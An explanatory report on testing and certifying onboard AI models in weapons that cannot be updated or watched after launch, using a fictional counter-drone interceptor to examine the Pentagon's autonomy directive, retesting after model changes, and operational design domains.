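# Pre-deployment assurance of onboard AI models: frozen models and models that learn in the field

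## Models that cannot be changed or watched after launch

Pre-deployment assurance means establishing, before a system's release, that it will behave as its makers claim. The makers of most software can also watch it in use and repair it later. But some AI models run on board weapons or devices that nobody can repair, observe or recall after release, so the decision to release them rests almost entirely on earlier testing.

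### What a trained model is

Ordinary software consists of rules that a programmer wrote. If a program for sorting objects in the sky treats anything with flapping wings as a bird, an engineer can find that line, read it and change it. Machine learning works differently. Developers take a very flexible formula, feed it a large number of examples with the right answers attached, and let a training algorithm adjust the numbers in the formula until its outputs mostly match those answers. The numbers are the model's parameters. In symbols, the model computes

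$$y = f(x;\theta)$$

where $x$ is the input (say, a camera image), $\theta$ is the full list of parameters, $f$ is the structure that combines them, and $y$ is the output (say, a score between 0 and 1 for "hostile drone"). Training sets $\theta$. Freezing a model means leaving $\theta$ alone afterwards.

A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and these generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a handbook for US government test teams. Inspection therefore catches few faults in such a model, though it catches many in ordinary code, and most of the evidence has to come from running the model.

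An image model that performs well under two test conditions may not perform well under conditions between them. Aircraft handling is more predictable. An aircraft that handles well at 200 knots and at 300 will very probably handle well at 250, because physics connects its behavior at the three speeds. The Department of Defense warns that small changes in a model's input can produce sharply different outputs, and that poor performance can occur intermittently across the whole range of conditions rather than mainly at the edges.

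### What the loss of the link takes away

A company that sells a phone app can recover from a mistake it missed in testing. Phones send back error reports, and the company sends out a corrected version or, in the worst case, switches the feature off remotely. Monitoring, patching and recall all require a working communication link between the maker and the device, and enough time to use it.

Jamming floods a radio receiver with noise so that it cannot pick out the signal meant for it. A jammed weapon cannot receive a patch or an order to abort, and if the opponent also jams the home station, the station cannot receive the weapon's reports. A unit can also lose contact by flying out of radio range or diving under water. Even with a perfect link, an operator has little chance to correct a weapon that reaches its target twenty seconds after launch.

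A munition that destroys itself on impact usually destroys its recordings too. If it hits the wrong object, the maker may never find out. Errors in service therefore do not add up to a record that anyone can learn from, and a year without complaints is weak evidence that the weapon works.

Some existing weapons can keep operating without a data link. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a Russian attack drone from 2025 that can operate where jamming denies radio control and that reportedly selects its own targets. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 strike on Russian airfields, pilots chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition, could pursue a target that an operator had already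 selected even if the data link failed. These cases differ in how much a person decides before the link is lost. The onboard software has to decide the rest, and its test record is the main reason to trust it.

Consider a fictional defensive interceptor, a small single-use aircraft that protects a military base from drones. A ground radar detects something, the crew launches the interceptor towards it, and jamming cuts the radio link on the way. An onboard camera model now has to distinguish a hostile drone from a bird or a crewed aircraft. If the model accepts the object as a target, the interceptor rams it. If the model rejects it, the interceptor turns away and comes down on empty ground. Nobody can overrule either choice. (In the United States such a weapon would come under the Pentagon's directive on weapon autonomy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).)

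### Frozen, updated or learning

Suppose the maker finishes training the camera model in March and the army stores 500 interceptors that use it. If nobody changes the model, an interceptor that flies five years later still has the parameters from March. That model is frozen for its whole service life. The model in a consumer device sold with no means of updating it is also frozen.

The army could instead arrange scheduled updates. Each quarter, the maker would gather new footage, train a new version at the factory and test it, and technicians would then install it on the stored units. The parameters still would not change between launch and the end of the mission. Sellers tend to obscure this. A firm may advertise a system that "learns from every engagement" when its staff retrain the model on recordings and the interceptor does not learn in flight.

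Scheduled updates let testers examine each version before it flies, but the testing must be repeated for every update. The operational testing rules in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) require testers to allow for the possibility that repeated training runs on the same inputs will produce different models. If retraining on identical data can produce a different model, a quarterly update trained on new data is a new model, and its makers cannot simply carry over the old model's test results.

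A model that learns in the field, unlike a frozen one, changes its own parameters or stored state using data it encounters in use, and acts on the result before anyone has tested it. This is usually called online learning. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then adapts to avoid brown surfaces. An observer might barely notice the change, but testers would want to know how it affects the vehicle on all other brown ground. The Department of Defense describes such systems as not yet widespread. Field learning matters more for machines that patrol and return than for a single-use interceptor, which has only its own few seconds of flight to learn from unless it can pass something on to the next one.

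### Why frozen parameters do not fix behaviour

A frozen model $f(x;\theta)$ on its own always gives the same answer to the same picture. Many systems, however, combine the current input with a memory of earlier ones, so their answer to the same picture can change.

The interceptor's camera delivers many frames a second, and any single frame may show only a dark smudge. A sensible designer would therefore keep a running score. Let $p_t$ be the model's score for frame $t$, and let the system compute

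$$s_t = 0.8\,s_{t-1} + 0.2\,p_t$$

and accept the object once $s_t$ exceeds 0.7. (These numbers are illustrative, as are all numbers for the interceptor.) Now take a frame that scores 0.6. If it follows a run of drone-like frames that had brought the running score to 0.9, the new score is 0.84 and the interceptor attacks. If it follows a run of bird-like frames with a running score of 0.1, the new score is 0.20 and the interceptor holds off. The picture and the parameters are identical, and the decisions are opposite. Neural networks with internal memory do the same thing in a form that is harder to read, and a language model with frozen parameters can answer one question in different ways depending on the text already in front of it.

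The interceptor would probably be unusable without its memory, but the memory makes its decision to attack depend on a whole sequence of frames. Testers therefore need to play through complete encounters from the moment of launch, because a collection of separate photographs only tests how the model scores single frames.

Strictly speaking, even this running score is a very small case of field learning, because data met in use changes the system's stored state. In practice, the effect on testing depends on when the system clears its memory. If every flight begins with $s_0 = 0$, testers can begin there too, and a representative set of encounters covers what the memory will do, so a frozen model of this sort can be tested as a frozen system. A patrol robot that carries its memory over from week to week can't be tested this way, because no trial before release begins from the state the robot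 will have reached in its sixth month. For assurance, it therefore counts as field learning, even though its parameters never change.

A frozen model may also behave differently than it did in the laboratory for more ordinary reasons. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small onboard processor, for instance by rounding its parameters, and the Department of Defense tells testers to consider the effects of compression or conversion. The evidence should come from the compressed version on the flight hardware. Testers may also be unable to repeat a result because they cannot recreate the input exactly. Two frames that look the same to a person differ in thousands of pixels, which can be enough to change a sensitive model's output.

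### Who produces the evidence and who decides

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave as claimed in stated conditions. Much of the evidence comes from test and evaluation, which means running the system in planned trials and judging from the results whether it is fit for use. This includes verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification serves the real purpose. For example, an interceptor model that handles the gulls and light aircraft listed in its specification passes verification, but it may still fail validation if the base lies under a migration route for geese.

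Machine-learning engineers use "validation" in another sense, which can mislead readers of test reports. Their validation dataset is the data they use to tune the model during development. A developer who reports 99% accuracy "on validation" may mean only that the model did well on data already used to tune it.

For this reason, much depends on who holds the test data. Developers produce the first evidence. Government test teams then run their own trials, and the armed services' operational test agencies judge the complete system in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense calls for an independent test dataset that shares no items with the developers' data and that testers withhold from the developers, because developers who know the test items will tune a model towards them, even without meaning to.

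Certification is a formal decision by an authority, not by the testers, that a specified version meets specified requirements. In US weapons programmes, separate authorities certify matters such as safety, airworthiness and cybersecurity, and an official called the milestone decision authority decides whether the programme moves to its next stage. The Pentagon's research and engineering office advises that official on the programmes it oversees, sometimes with its own analysis of the test data.

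Officials who decide on deployment are also under pressure to say yes. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in a November 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to employ counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. This is partly fair, since a base without interceptors is in danger too. But refusals must now be recorded and reported, and an official who means to refuse on the evidence needs a claim precise enough for evidence to settle.

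The interceptor's claim is that it wrongly accepts fewer than 1 in 100 of the non-targets presented to it. A wrong acceptance is what statisticians call a false positive, so the requirement is

$$\frac{\text{non-targets accepted}}{\text{all non-targets presented}} < 0.01$$

A non-target is a bird or a crewed aircraft. "Presented" means that the interceptor, with its link jammed, flies at the object and runs the whole encounter through to a decision.

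The claim does not cover missed drones. A model that rejected everything would meet it, so the base needs a separate requirement for detection. The claim also does not limit the share of attacks that hit the wrong target. Suppose the interceptor meets 980 non-targets and 20 hostile drones, and it wrongly accepts 9 of the non-targets and correctly accepts 18 of the drones. It has met the claim, but 9 of its 27 attacks, or a third, were mistakes.

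The claim also counts birds and aircraft together. If 1,000 non-targets included 990 birds and 10 crewed aircraft, nine wrong acceptances would meet the requirement even if all nine were aircraft. Each would be an unintended engagement, meaning force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A certifying authority would have good reason to ask for separate results on aircraft.

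### Outdated or untested

If the interceptor's model is frozen, testers can examine the exact version that will fly, with the same parameters, the same processor and the same empty memory at launch, so their results apply to the system the base will use. But the interceptor's surroundings keep changing. A new type of crewed aircraft with several small rotors may look more like a drone than any crewed aircraft in the March training data, and the wrong-acceptance rate would then rise even though the interceptor had not changed.

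People have often compensated for this sort of ageing. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out new techniques. An interceptor cut off from its crew has nobody to improvise such changes. Its behaviour also stays the same while opponents study it, and the Department of Defense counts that predictability as a disadvantage of static systems against an enemy who adapts.

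A reusable interceptor that adjusted its own parameters after every patrol might learn to recognise the new aircraft. But the Department of Defense points out that test results for such a system are only a snapshot, and that its performance can drift. It may also suffer "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning displaces nearly all of the original training. The risk grows when everyday situations do not cover the ones that matter. After a season of encountering gulls, the interceptor may have lost its ability to recognise a light aircraft that passes the base once a year, and nobody will have tested the version that encounters that aircraft.

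## What the Pentagon's directive on weapon autonomy requires before fielding

The Pentagon's main rules for releasing a weapon like the interceptor are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from November 2012. The directive is internal policy that binds the Pentagon and the armed services, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, points out in its review of the 2023 text that the directive does not bind other agencies such as the CIA.

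### Which version is in force

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. That deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force. Anyone relying on it should first check the Pentagon's list of current issuances.

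The memorandum leaves the content of the update largely open. The new text must respect the chain of command and fit a policy of faster AI adoption. That policy also calls for testing and for "controllable" systems, meaning that people can monitor their operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. In another sign of a move towards more autonomy, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes targeting doctrine from April 2026 as saying that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

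*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports plans for a new command that would start work by October 2027 and have "service-like authorities". The directive currently makes the service secretaries, the head of Special Operations Command and the directors of defence agencies responsible for testing weapons and submitting them for review. Whoever drafts the update will have to decide whether to give the new command the same responsibilities.

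### Which weapons need senior approval

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can select targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group means something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than all tanks of a given model.

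Autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials unless they fall under an exemption. The Department of Defense exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and that engage only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again by engaging only materiel;
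- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attack, against materiel.

The directive defines target selection as the identification of a target for engagement. On that wording, the interceptor's onboard model selects the target, because it classifies the radar contact as a hostile drone or a goose. The interceptor's makers might argue that it is semi-autonomous because the crew chose the contact before launch. The directive treats fire-and-forget homing munitions as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets they selected. But the interceptor's crew chose the contact before anyone or anything had identified it as a target.

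The makers might instead rely on the exemption for defending bases, since the interceptor defends a base and drones are materiel. However, that exemption covers only operator-supervised weapons, which must let operators stop an engagement "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Nobody can call off the interceptor once an opponent has jammed it. A programme office could reply that the definition covers what the weapon is "designed" to allow, and that the design includes a working abort link, but this reply is weak when the makers expect jamming routinely. A programme office that is unsure can ask the Pentagon's Autonomous Weapon System Working Group for advice. The directive also calls for acquisition guidance requiring programmes to document any exemption before development and again before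 fielding.

Lost communication links create a similar difficulty for weapons that seem clearly semi-autonomous. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted by reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, or whether the human's selection of the target no longer applies.

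The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version has no such rule. Officials now have to work from the general definitions and from a requirement that a weapon operate only within the time and area its commander intended.

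### The two approvals

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a non-exempt weapon before formal development. Formal development begins at an acquisition decision called Milestone B for major programmes, and after the preliminary design review for others. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Fielding means putting the weapon into operational use, so a prototype that a unit takes into combat counts.

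| Matter | What reviewers verify before development | What reviewers verify before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and doctrine allow it |
| Limits on an engagement | The weapon keeps to the intended time, area and other limits, or else stops or obtains operator input | No separate check |
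| Non-targets | The design and planned use account for risks to them | No separate check |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, with a monitoring regime |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that the system can be reprogrammed quickly |
| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate, controls are understandable, and operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
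| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

Because of the requirement to stop or obtain operator input, a jammed interceptor can only turn away. The weapon's acceptability therefore depends partly on that manoeuvre, and the reviewers need evidence that it works. They explicitly check the limits and the risks to non-targets only at the development stage, when they have a design and a plan but few test results. A careful reviewer would check both again before fielding, as part of the broader review of testing.

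The directive sets no numerical threshold for any of these checks. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive makes the research and engineering office responsible for overseeing how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set. The interceptor's limit of 1 wrong acceptance in 100 is therefore the programme's own figure, and the reviewers could find it too lax.

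In cases of urgent military need, any one of the four officials involved in the two reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews. The waiver covers the senior approvals and the checks in the table. The testing rules are in a separate part of the directive and still apply, so the services must test the weapon, but no senior panel has to agree that the results are good enough. The waiver clause in the 2012 directive expressly kept the legal review, and the 2023 clause dropped that exception, although another paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

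### Testing, and testing again after a change

Section 3 of the directive also applies to semi-autonomous and exempt weapons, whichever acquisition route a programme takes. The interceptor therefore has to be tested however it is classified, although its classification determines who has to approve it.

Systems must undergo realistic developmental and operational tests to show that they work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries" who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". A trial in which the target drones fly straight and level would not meet this requirement. Testers must also analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour and verify that any AI is robust according to its design requirements.

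Initial operational test and evaluation is the first full trial of a system in realistic conditions. Afterward, the services must collect system data and test "any further changes", as directed by the Pentagon's chief operational tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Those tests must identify any new operating states (variables or vectors that reflect the system's status). The state transition matrix describes which states the system can move between.

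Suppose the interceptor has four states: transit, inspect, attack and abort. Write 1 where it can go from the state in the row to the state in the column, and 0 where it cannot:

| From / to | Transit | Inspect | Attack | Abort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Inspect | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Abort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zero between transit and attack means the interceptor cannot attack something it has not inspected. The zeros in the bottom row mean an abort is final.

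Now suppose that crews complain about wasted interceptors, and an engineer lets the interceptor resume transit when it rejects an object, so that it can look for another. In the table, a single 0 becomes a 1, in the inspect row and the transit column. Before the change, each flight inspected one object. Now a flight may inspect several, including some that the crew never saw on radar. If the model wrongly accepts 0.9% of non-targets, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance among five non-targets is

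$$1-(1-0.009)^5 \approx 0.044$$

or about 4.4%, compared with 0.9% when the flight inspected a single non-target. The model still satisfies its claim, which counts errors per object presented. But the weapon is now considerably more dangerous per flight, and tests of single encounters would not have revealed it. This is a good reason for the directive's provision that a change to the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system. Adding a fifth state, such as loitering over the base, would require tests of how the interceptor behaves in that state. In both cases the chief operational tester decides what testing to order.

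The matrix is much less useful for catching changes in a trained model. If retraining raises the wrong-acceptance rate from 0.6% to 1.2%, the claim made for the interceptor no longer holds, but its matrix still has the same four states and the same ones and zeros. A programme could make the deterioration visible by replacing the ones with measured probabilities for each kind of object. The directive does not require this, and retraining comes under its more general rule about "any further changes".

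### What happened to the regression test

The Department of Defense's 2012 version was more specific about how to test. After any change, testers had to run regression tests on the software, repeating earlier tests to check whether anything that had worked no longer did. Each new or revised operating state then had to be tested, and the chief operational tester could decide only whether to repeat the operational tests of the whole system.

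The 2023 version replaces the regression test with testing by the "best-available DoD means and methods". It also puts the tests of new operating states under the chief operational tester's direction and adds data collection and monitoring. The looser wording has some merit, because a regression test on last year's pictures might show that an updated model still recognises last year's aircraft but miss a new fault elsewhere. However, a regression test has a known baseline, and a programme cannot easily claim to have done one when it hasn't, whereas "best-available" leaves more to negotiate when the schedule is short.

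Both versions of the directive apply these tests to "critical safety features", but neither defines the term. If the interceptor's programme lists only the arming switch and the abort function, a retrained model might fly without anyone remeasuring how often it wrongly accepts a target. The programme should add the ability to reject birds and crewed aircraft to that list before the first test.

### Two requirements that assume a reachable weapon

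Before fielding, testers must have shown that the system can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found in later use. Section 3 adds a test that AI algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". There must also be a monitoring regime to identify and address changes in the environment, the data inputs and how units use the weapon.

The army can meet the reprogramming requirement for its 500 stored interceptors. Suppose a trial shows that the model mistakes a new crewed aircraft with several rotors for a drone. If the maker retrains the model in 3 days, testers examine the new version for 10 days, and technicians then install it on 50 interceptors a day, the whole stock has the correction after 23 days. These figures are illustrative, and the directive sets no deadline. Until the correction is installed, the commander has to choose between grounding the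 interceptors and flying them with a known fault. A jammed interceptor already in flight cannot receive the correction.

Staff can also monitor from the ground. They can track, without a radio link to the weapon, which aircraft use the airspace around the base, what new drones the opponent flies, and whether crews have started launching at dusk although the tests took place at noon. They can also film engagements from the base and fly a few interceptors from the stock against known objects. They cannot see the onboard camera's view during a jammed attack, so they may learn that the surroundings have changed but not how the model responds. It is uncertain whether programmes do even this much monitoring. In a congressional watchdog's survey of 10 officials on military AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's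 *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

A reviewer can reasonably accept a weapon that operators cannot reach in flight if the weapons still in stock can be corrected and someone is monitoring the operating environment. Accepting a weapon whose maker had permanently sealed the software at the factory would be hard to justify, because the maker could not demonstrate reprogramming and the only correction left would be to withdraw the stock.

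### Does a model that changes itself count as changed?

The Department of Defense does not ban field learning, and its directive does not mention it. The rules' effect on a system such as a reusable interceptor that adjusts its own parameters after every patrol therefore depends on how officials apply wording meant for changes made by engineers.

On an ordinary reading, each adjustment is one of the "further changes" that require testing. The rule does not distinguish an engineer's edit from an automatic one, and neither does its purpose, which is to ensure that critical safety features have not been degraded. Testing after the next engagement would be too late to serve that purpose. If officials read the rule this way, the interceptor may learn in the field but may not use what it has learned until testers have examined the result, so in practice the learning would take effect through scheduled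 updates.

A developer's strongest reply is that the Pentagon approved a system that includes a learning procedure, and following that procedure no more changes the system than turning on the heating changes a thermostat. Officials who accept this argument should insist on a much larger test programme at the start. The developer would have to show that every model the procedure might produce, from whatever the interceptor meets on patrol, wrongly accepts fewer than 1 non-target in 100, rather than showing this for a single model. The developer might add that a learning weapon is very easily "reprogrammed on new input data", but the reviewers check whether unintended behaviour can be corrected promptly, and a weapon that adjusts itself may equally well introduce such behaviour.

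The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector" reflecting the system's status. If that includes the model's parameters, every adjustment creates a new operating state, and the weapon produces new states faster than anyone could test them. The more workable reading covers only modes such as transit and attack. Under that reading, learning creates no new states and falls outside the state tests, so it is again covered mostly by the general rule on changes.

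A variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. Learning in flight can change only the algorithms, because the other items depend on what people intend or expect. The model therefore needs a new review only if its new parameters amount to a substantially different algorithm. A reviewer should judge this by the model's behaviour. A developer could argue that the algorithm is the structure $f$ and that only the parameters $\theta$ have changed, but a model with the same structure and different parameters can behave in an entirely different way.

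Gradual drift makes this hard to apply. Suppose the wrong-acceptance rate starts at 0.6% and rises by 0.05 percentage points per patrol. No single patrol makes a substantial difference, but after eight patrols the rate reaches 1% and the weapon no longer meets its claim. The directive correctly requires comparing a variant with the previously approved weapon rather than with last week's version. However, someone still has to measure the change, and the directive doesn't specify how often.

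ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a memorandum of 28 September 2026 stops the services from repeating a weapons safety review of the same counter-drone system for the same use unless "a material change creates new risk". That condition is nearly circular for a retrained or self-modified model, because finding out whether the change created a new risk requires testing. But the memorandum limits safety reviews, and nothing in ExecutiveGov's account suggests that it lifts the directive's requirement to test changes.

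### Criticism, defence and bills in Congress

Human Rights Watch objects that the 2023 version kept the waiver and never defined "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also objects to the phrase "sufficient confidence", which appears six times in the 2023 text where the 2012 version had tests that would "ensure" the result. This last objection is not very persuasive, because no finite number of trials can ensure that a trained model works. A confidence standard at least leads readers to ask how much confidence is enough, though the directive does not specify an amount.

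Its complaint about secrecy is harder to dismiss. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual systems. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review is demanding or whether most programmes end up exempt from it.

Defenders of the directive think its flexibility is a strength. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official assigned to update it in 2022, told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that the drafters meant the current version to adapt to new technology. He trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Just Security also argues against an overhaul but would tighten the definitions, particularly how closely bounded a "specific target group" must be. It notes that US diplomats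 defended the vagueness of "appropriate" judgment in 2016 because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is a fair argument about human judgment, but it is weaker for the testing rules, because a programme needs to know in advance which changes will trigger a retest.

Officials have also described the directive as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop". The 2023 version does not require this. It allows weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, subject to approval or an exemption.

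Congress could put some of the rules into statute, which the Pentagon could not rewrite. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill, which had not reached the floor as of June 2026, would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June, goes further. It would write into law the two reviews, the tests after changes, continuous monitoring "to the greatest extent possible" and the demonstration of quick revision. It would also require a weapon's design to limit its authorised actions, targets and area, and would bar the weapon from expanding or modifying those limits without explicit human authorisation. A model could apparently still adjust its parameters within those limits.

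Two other provisions of the bill would affect the interceptor more directly. The first would withdraw the exemption for base defence where the engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure, so an interceptor at a base beside a town would need the full review. The second would revive the 2012 rule on lost communications and extend it to autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If its link were jammed, the interceptor could attack only a target that an authorised operator had already selected. If a radar blip does not count as a selected target, the interceptor would have to turn away whenever an opponent jammed its link. That would protect the light aircraft, but it would also give any attacker with a jammer a way past the base's defences.

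## Stating the conditions in which a model is certified to work

The interceptor's makers claim that it wrongly accepts fewer than 1 in 100 of the non-targets it meets. That claim is incomplete until they state where, when and in what weather it holds, because a camera model may stay well within the limit on clear afternoons but far exceed it in snow. An operational design domain is the written set of conditions in which a maker claims, and an authority certifies, that a system works.

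### From cars to aircraft

The term comes from SAE J3016, a vocabulary standard for automated driving. It defines the domain as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include the surroundings, the place, the time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features, according to the wording quoted in Claytex's *Understanding Operational Design Domain to create Informed Safety in Autonomous Vehicles Deployment*. A motorway autopilot, for example, might have a domain of dry, divided roads in daylight. Two later standards, BSI PAS 1883 and ISO 34503, give carmakers a common structure for describing such domains, and Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* describes their use in rail transport, logistics and mobile robotics.

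Under the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, a developer must define the conditions in which a vehicle will operate and show that it drives safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by a manoeuvre such as stopping. A developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough may have to restrict the conditions further. A jammed interceptor has no driver to hand control to, so it can reach a safe state only by turning away.

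In civil aviation, a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapts the idea to machine learning and splits it in two. The operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system, such as altitude and weather. The operational design domain describes the conditions for the part that contains the model, and it adds conditions that appear only in the sensor's data, such as image brightness, contrast, and blur from a vibrating camera. The split is useful because a camera model receives light rain as a low-contrast image, and two showers that a weather station records identically may look quite different through a wet lens.

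The model's limits may be narrower than the system's, in which case something other than the model has to handle the remaining conditions. The model's limits may also depend on one another. For example, a model might work down to 500 metres' visibility by day but need 1,000 metres at dusk.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) contrasts the aviation approach with the one for road vehicles. Developers of self-driving cars define a domain from scenarios, such as another car cutting in. The aviation approach starts from the data, with a range for each parameter and categories for the kinds of data the model may encounter. The interceptor needs both, because ranges of light and contrast describe single frames well, but only a scenario captures the order of the frames.

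A weapons programme can use EASA's method but cannot rely on its approval. The concept paper is civil guidance and covers only systems that a person can override at any time. A jammed interceptor would fall into EASA's highest category of autonomy, for which the paper offers no guidance yet. EASA also accepts only models that stay frozen after approval, and initially excludes the most safety-critical uses.

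EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular branches of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). Developers still have to choose how to describe a domain. In *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, Werner (2025) found no prescribed format and devised a table based on the road standard ISO 34503.

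### A domain for the interceptor

The makers first list whatever could change the camera's picture. Torens and Gupta (2025), who work on drone certification at the German Aerospace Center, suggest factors such as altitude, lighting, rain, snow, fog and a geographical boundary. They give the example of limiting operation to between 10 am and 2 pm. Any crew can check this limit with a clock, but the time is only an indirect measure of the light, and noon under a thunderstorm may be darker than a clear evening. A light meter is a better guide to whether the camera has the light it needs.

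Every limit needs someone or something to measure it, and an instruction for what happens beyond it. The interceptor's domain might look like this, with illustrative values:

| Factor | Values included | Limit | Who or what checks it | Beyond the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | Day, dusk, moonlit night | At least 0.1 lux | Crew, with a light meter | Crew does not launch |
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow | Visibility of at least 500 m | Crew, with the base's weather station | Crew does not launch |
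| Background | Open sky, trees, buildings | Within 3 km of the base | Onboard navigation | Interceptor turns away |
| Object | Hostile drone, gull, goose, light aeroplane, helicopter | These five only | Nobody, directly | Crew suspends launches if it learns of another type nearby |

The distance limit substitutes for a limit on backgrounds. The makers can photograph everything within 3 km of the base, but beyond that the background below the interceptor might be a lake that no test included.

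The condition in the last row is difficult to check. The interceptor carries a model because nobody knows what the object is, so nobody can confirm beforehand that it belongs to one of the five classes. The crew can only watch for indirect signs. For example, if an air-taxi company starts flying from the next town, the airspace authority should tell the crew, who should suspend launches until testers have tried the model on the new aircraft.

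Conditions can also change after the crew measures them. If fog can cut visibility by 100 metres a minute and a flight lasts two minutes, the crew should require 700 metres at launch to be sure of 500 metres at the encounter. Onboard checks for unfamiliar images may help in flight, but the interceptor should depend on them as little as possible, because they are much harder to verify than a light meter on the ground.

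### Checking that the tests cover the domain

Three light levels, four weather types, three backgrounds and five object classes make

$$3 \times 4 \times 3 \times 5 = 180$$

combinations. The hostile drone accounts for 36 of them and non-targets for the other 144. Suppose all 144 are equally common, and the interceptor attacks every light aeroplane it meets in fog at dusk against trees but makes no other mistakes. Its wrong-acceptance rate is 1/144, or about 0.7%, so it meets its claim while attacking every aircraft in that situation. Testers could miss this entirely if they never tried that combination.

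Trying all 180 may cost too much, since somebody has to fly a helicopter in snow at night. A cheaper plan is to cover every *pair* of values at least once, on the assumption that most faults come from one condition or from two acting together. This takes at least 20 cases, because there are 5 × 4 = 20 pairings of object and weather, and a single case can contain only one of them. Twenty is also enough, as this plan shows:

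| Object | Clear | Rain | Fog | Snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile drone | Day, sky | Dusk, buildings | Night, trees | Day, sky |
| Gull | Dusk, trees | Night, sky | Day, buildings | Dusk, trees |
| Goose | Night, buildings | Day, trees | Dusk, sky | Night, buildings |
| Light aeroplane | Day, sky | Dusk, buildings | Night, trees | Day, sky |
| Helicopter | Dusk, trees | Night, sky | Day, buildings | Dusk, trees |

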